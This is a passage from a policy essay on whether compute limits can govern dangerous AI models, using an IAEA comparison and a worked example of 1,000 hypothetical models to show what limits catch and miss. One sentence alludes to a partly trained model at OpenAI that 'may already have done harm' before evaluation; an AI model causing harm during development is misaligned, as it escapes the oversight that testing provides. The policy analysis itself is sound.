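Defenders of compute limits can reasonably reply that a limit can work without proof of what each model can do. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks uranium and plutonium without first proving that a country could build a working bomb, because any such bomb requires one of those materials. Similarly, an upper bound on a site's computation can show that the site did not train a very large model from scratch, whatever such a model could have done.

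A limit also takes effect earlier than a test. Evaluators need at least a partly trained model, and by then someone may have stolen it or, as at OpenAI, it may already have done harm. If a limit stops the training run, there is nothing to steal. A limit on total compute also restricts how many copies a state or company can run at once, even if it got the model from someone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers would train 1,000 models without the limit. Fifty are above the limit, and 10 of those are dangerous. The other 950 are below it, and 10 of those are also dangerous. If everyone obeys, the limit prevents half of the dangerous models without anyone having to test them. It also prevents 40 harmless ones, which is a real drawback. But inspectors who confirm that everyone obeyed still can't conclude that no dangerous model exists, because 10 remain among the 950.

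The usefulness of a compute limit therefore depends on how much compute the dangerous capability requires. A limit makes sense for capabilities that only the largest training runs can produce, at least until better methods reduce the compute they need or someone copies the weights. It does very little about a model like the satellite company's. A limit low enough to cover 16 A800s would also cover many university laboratories, so governments that worry about such models would have to control the data, the customers or the use instead.
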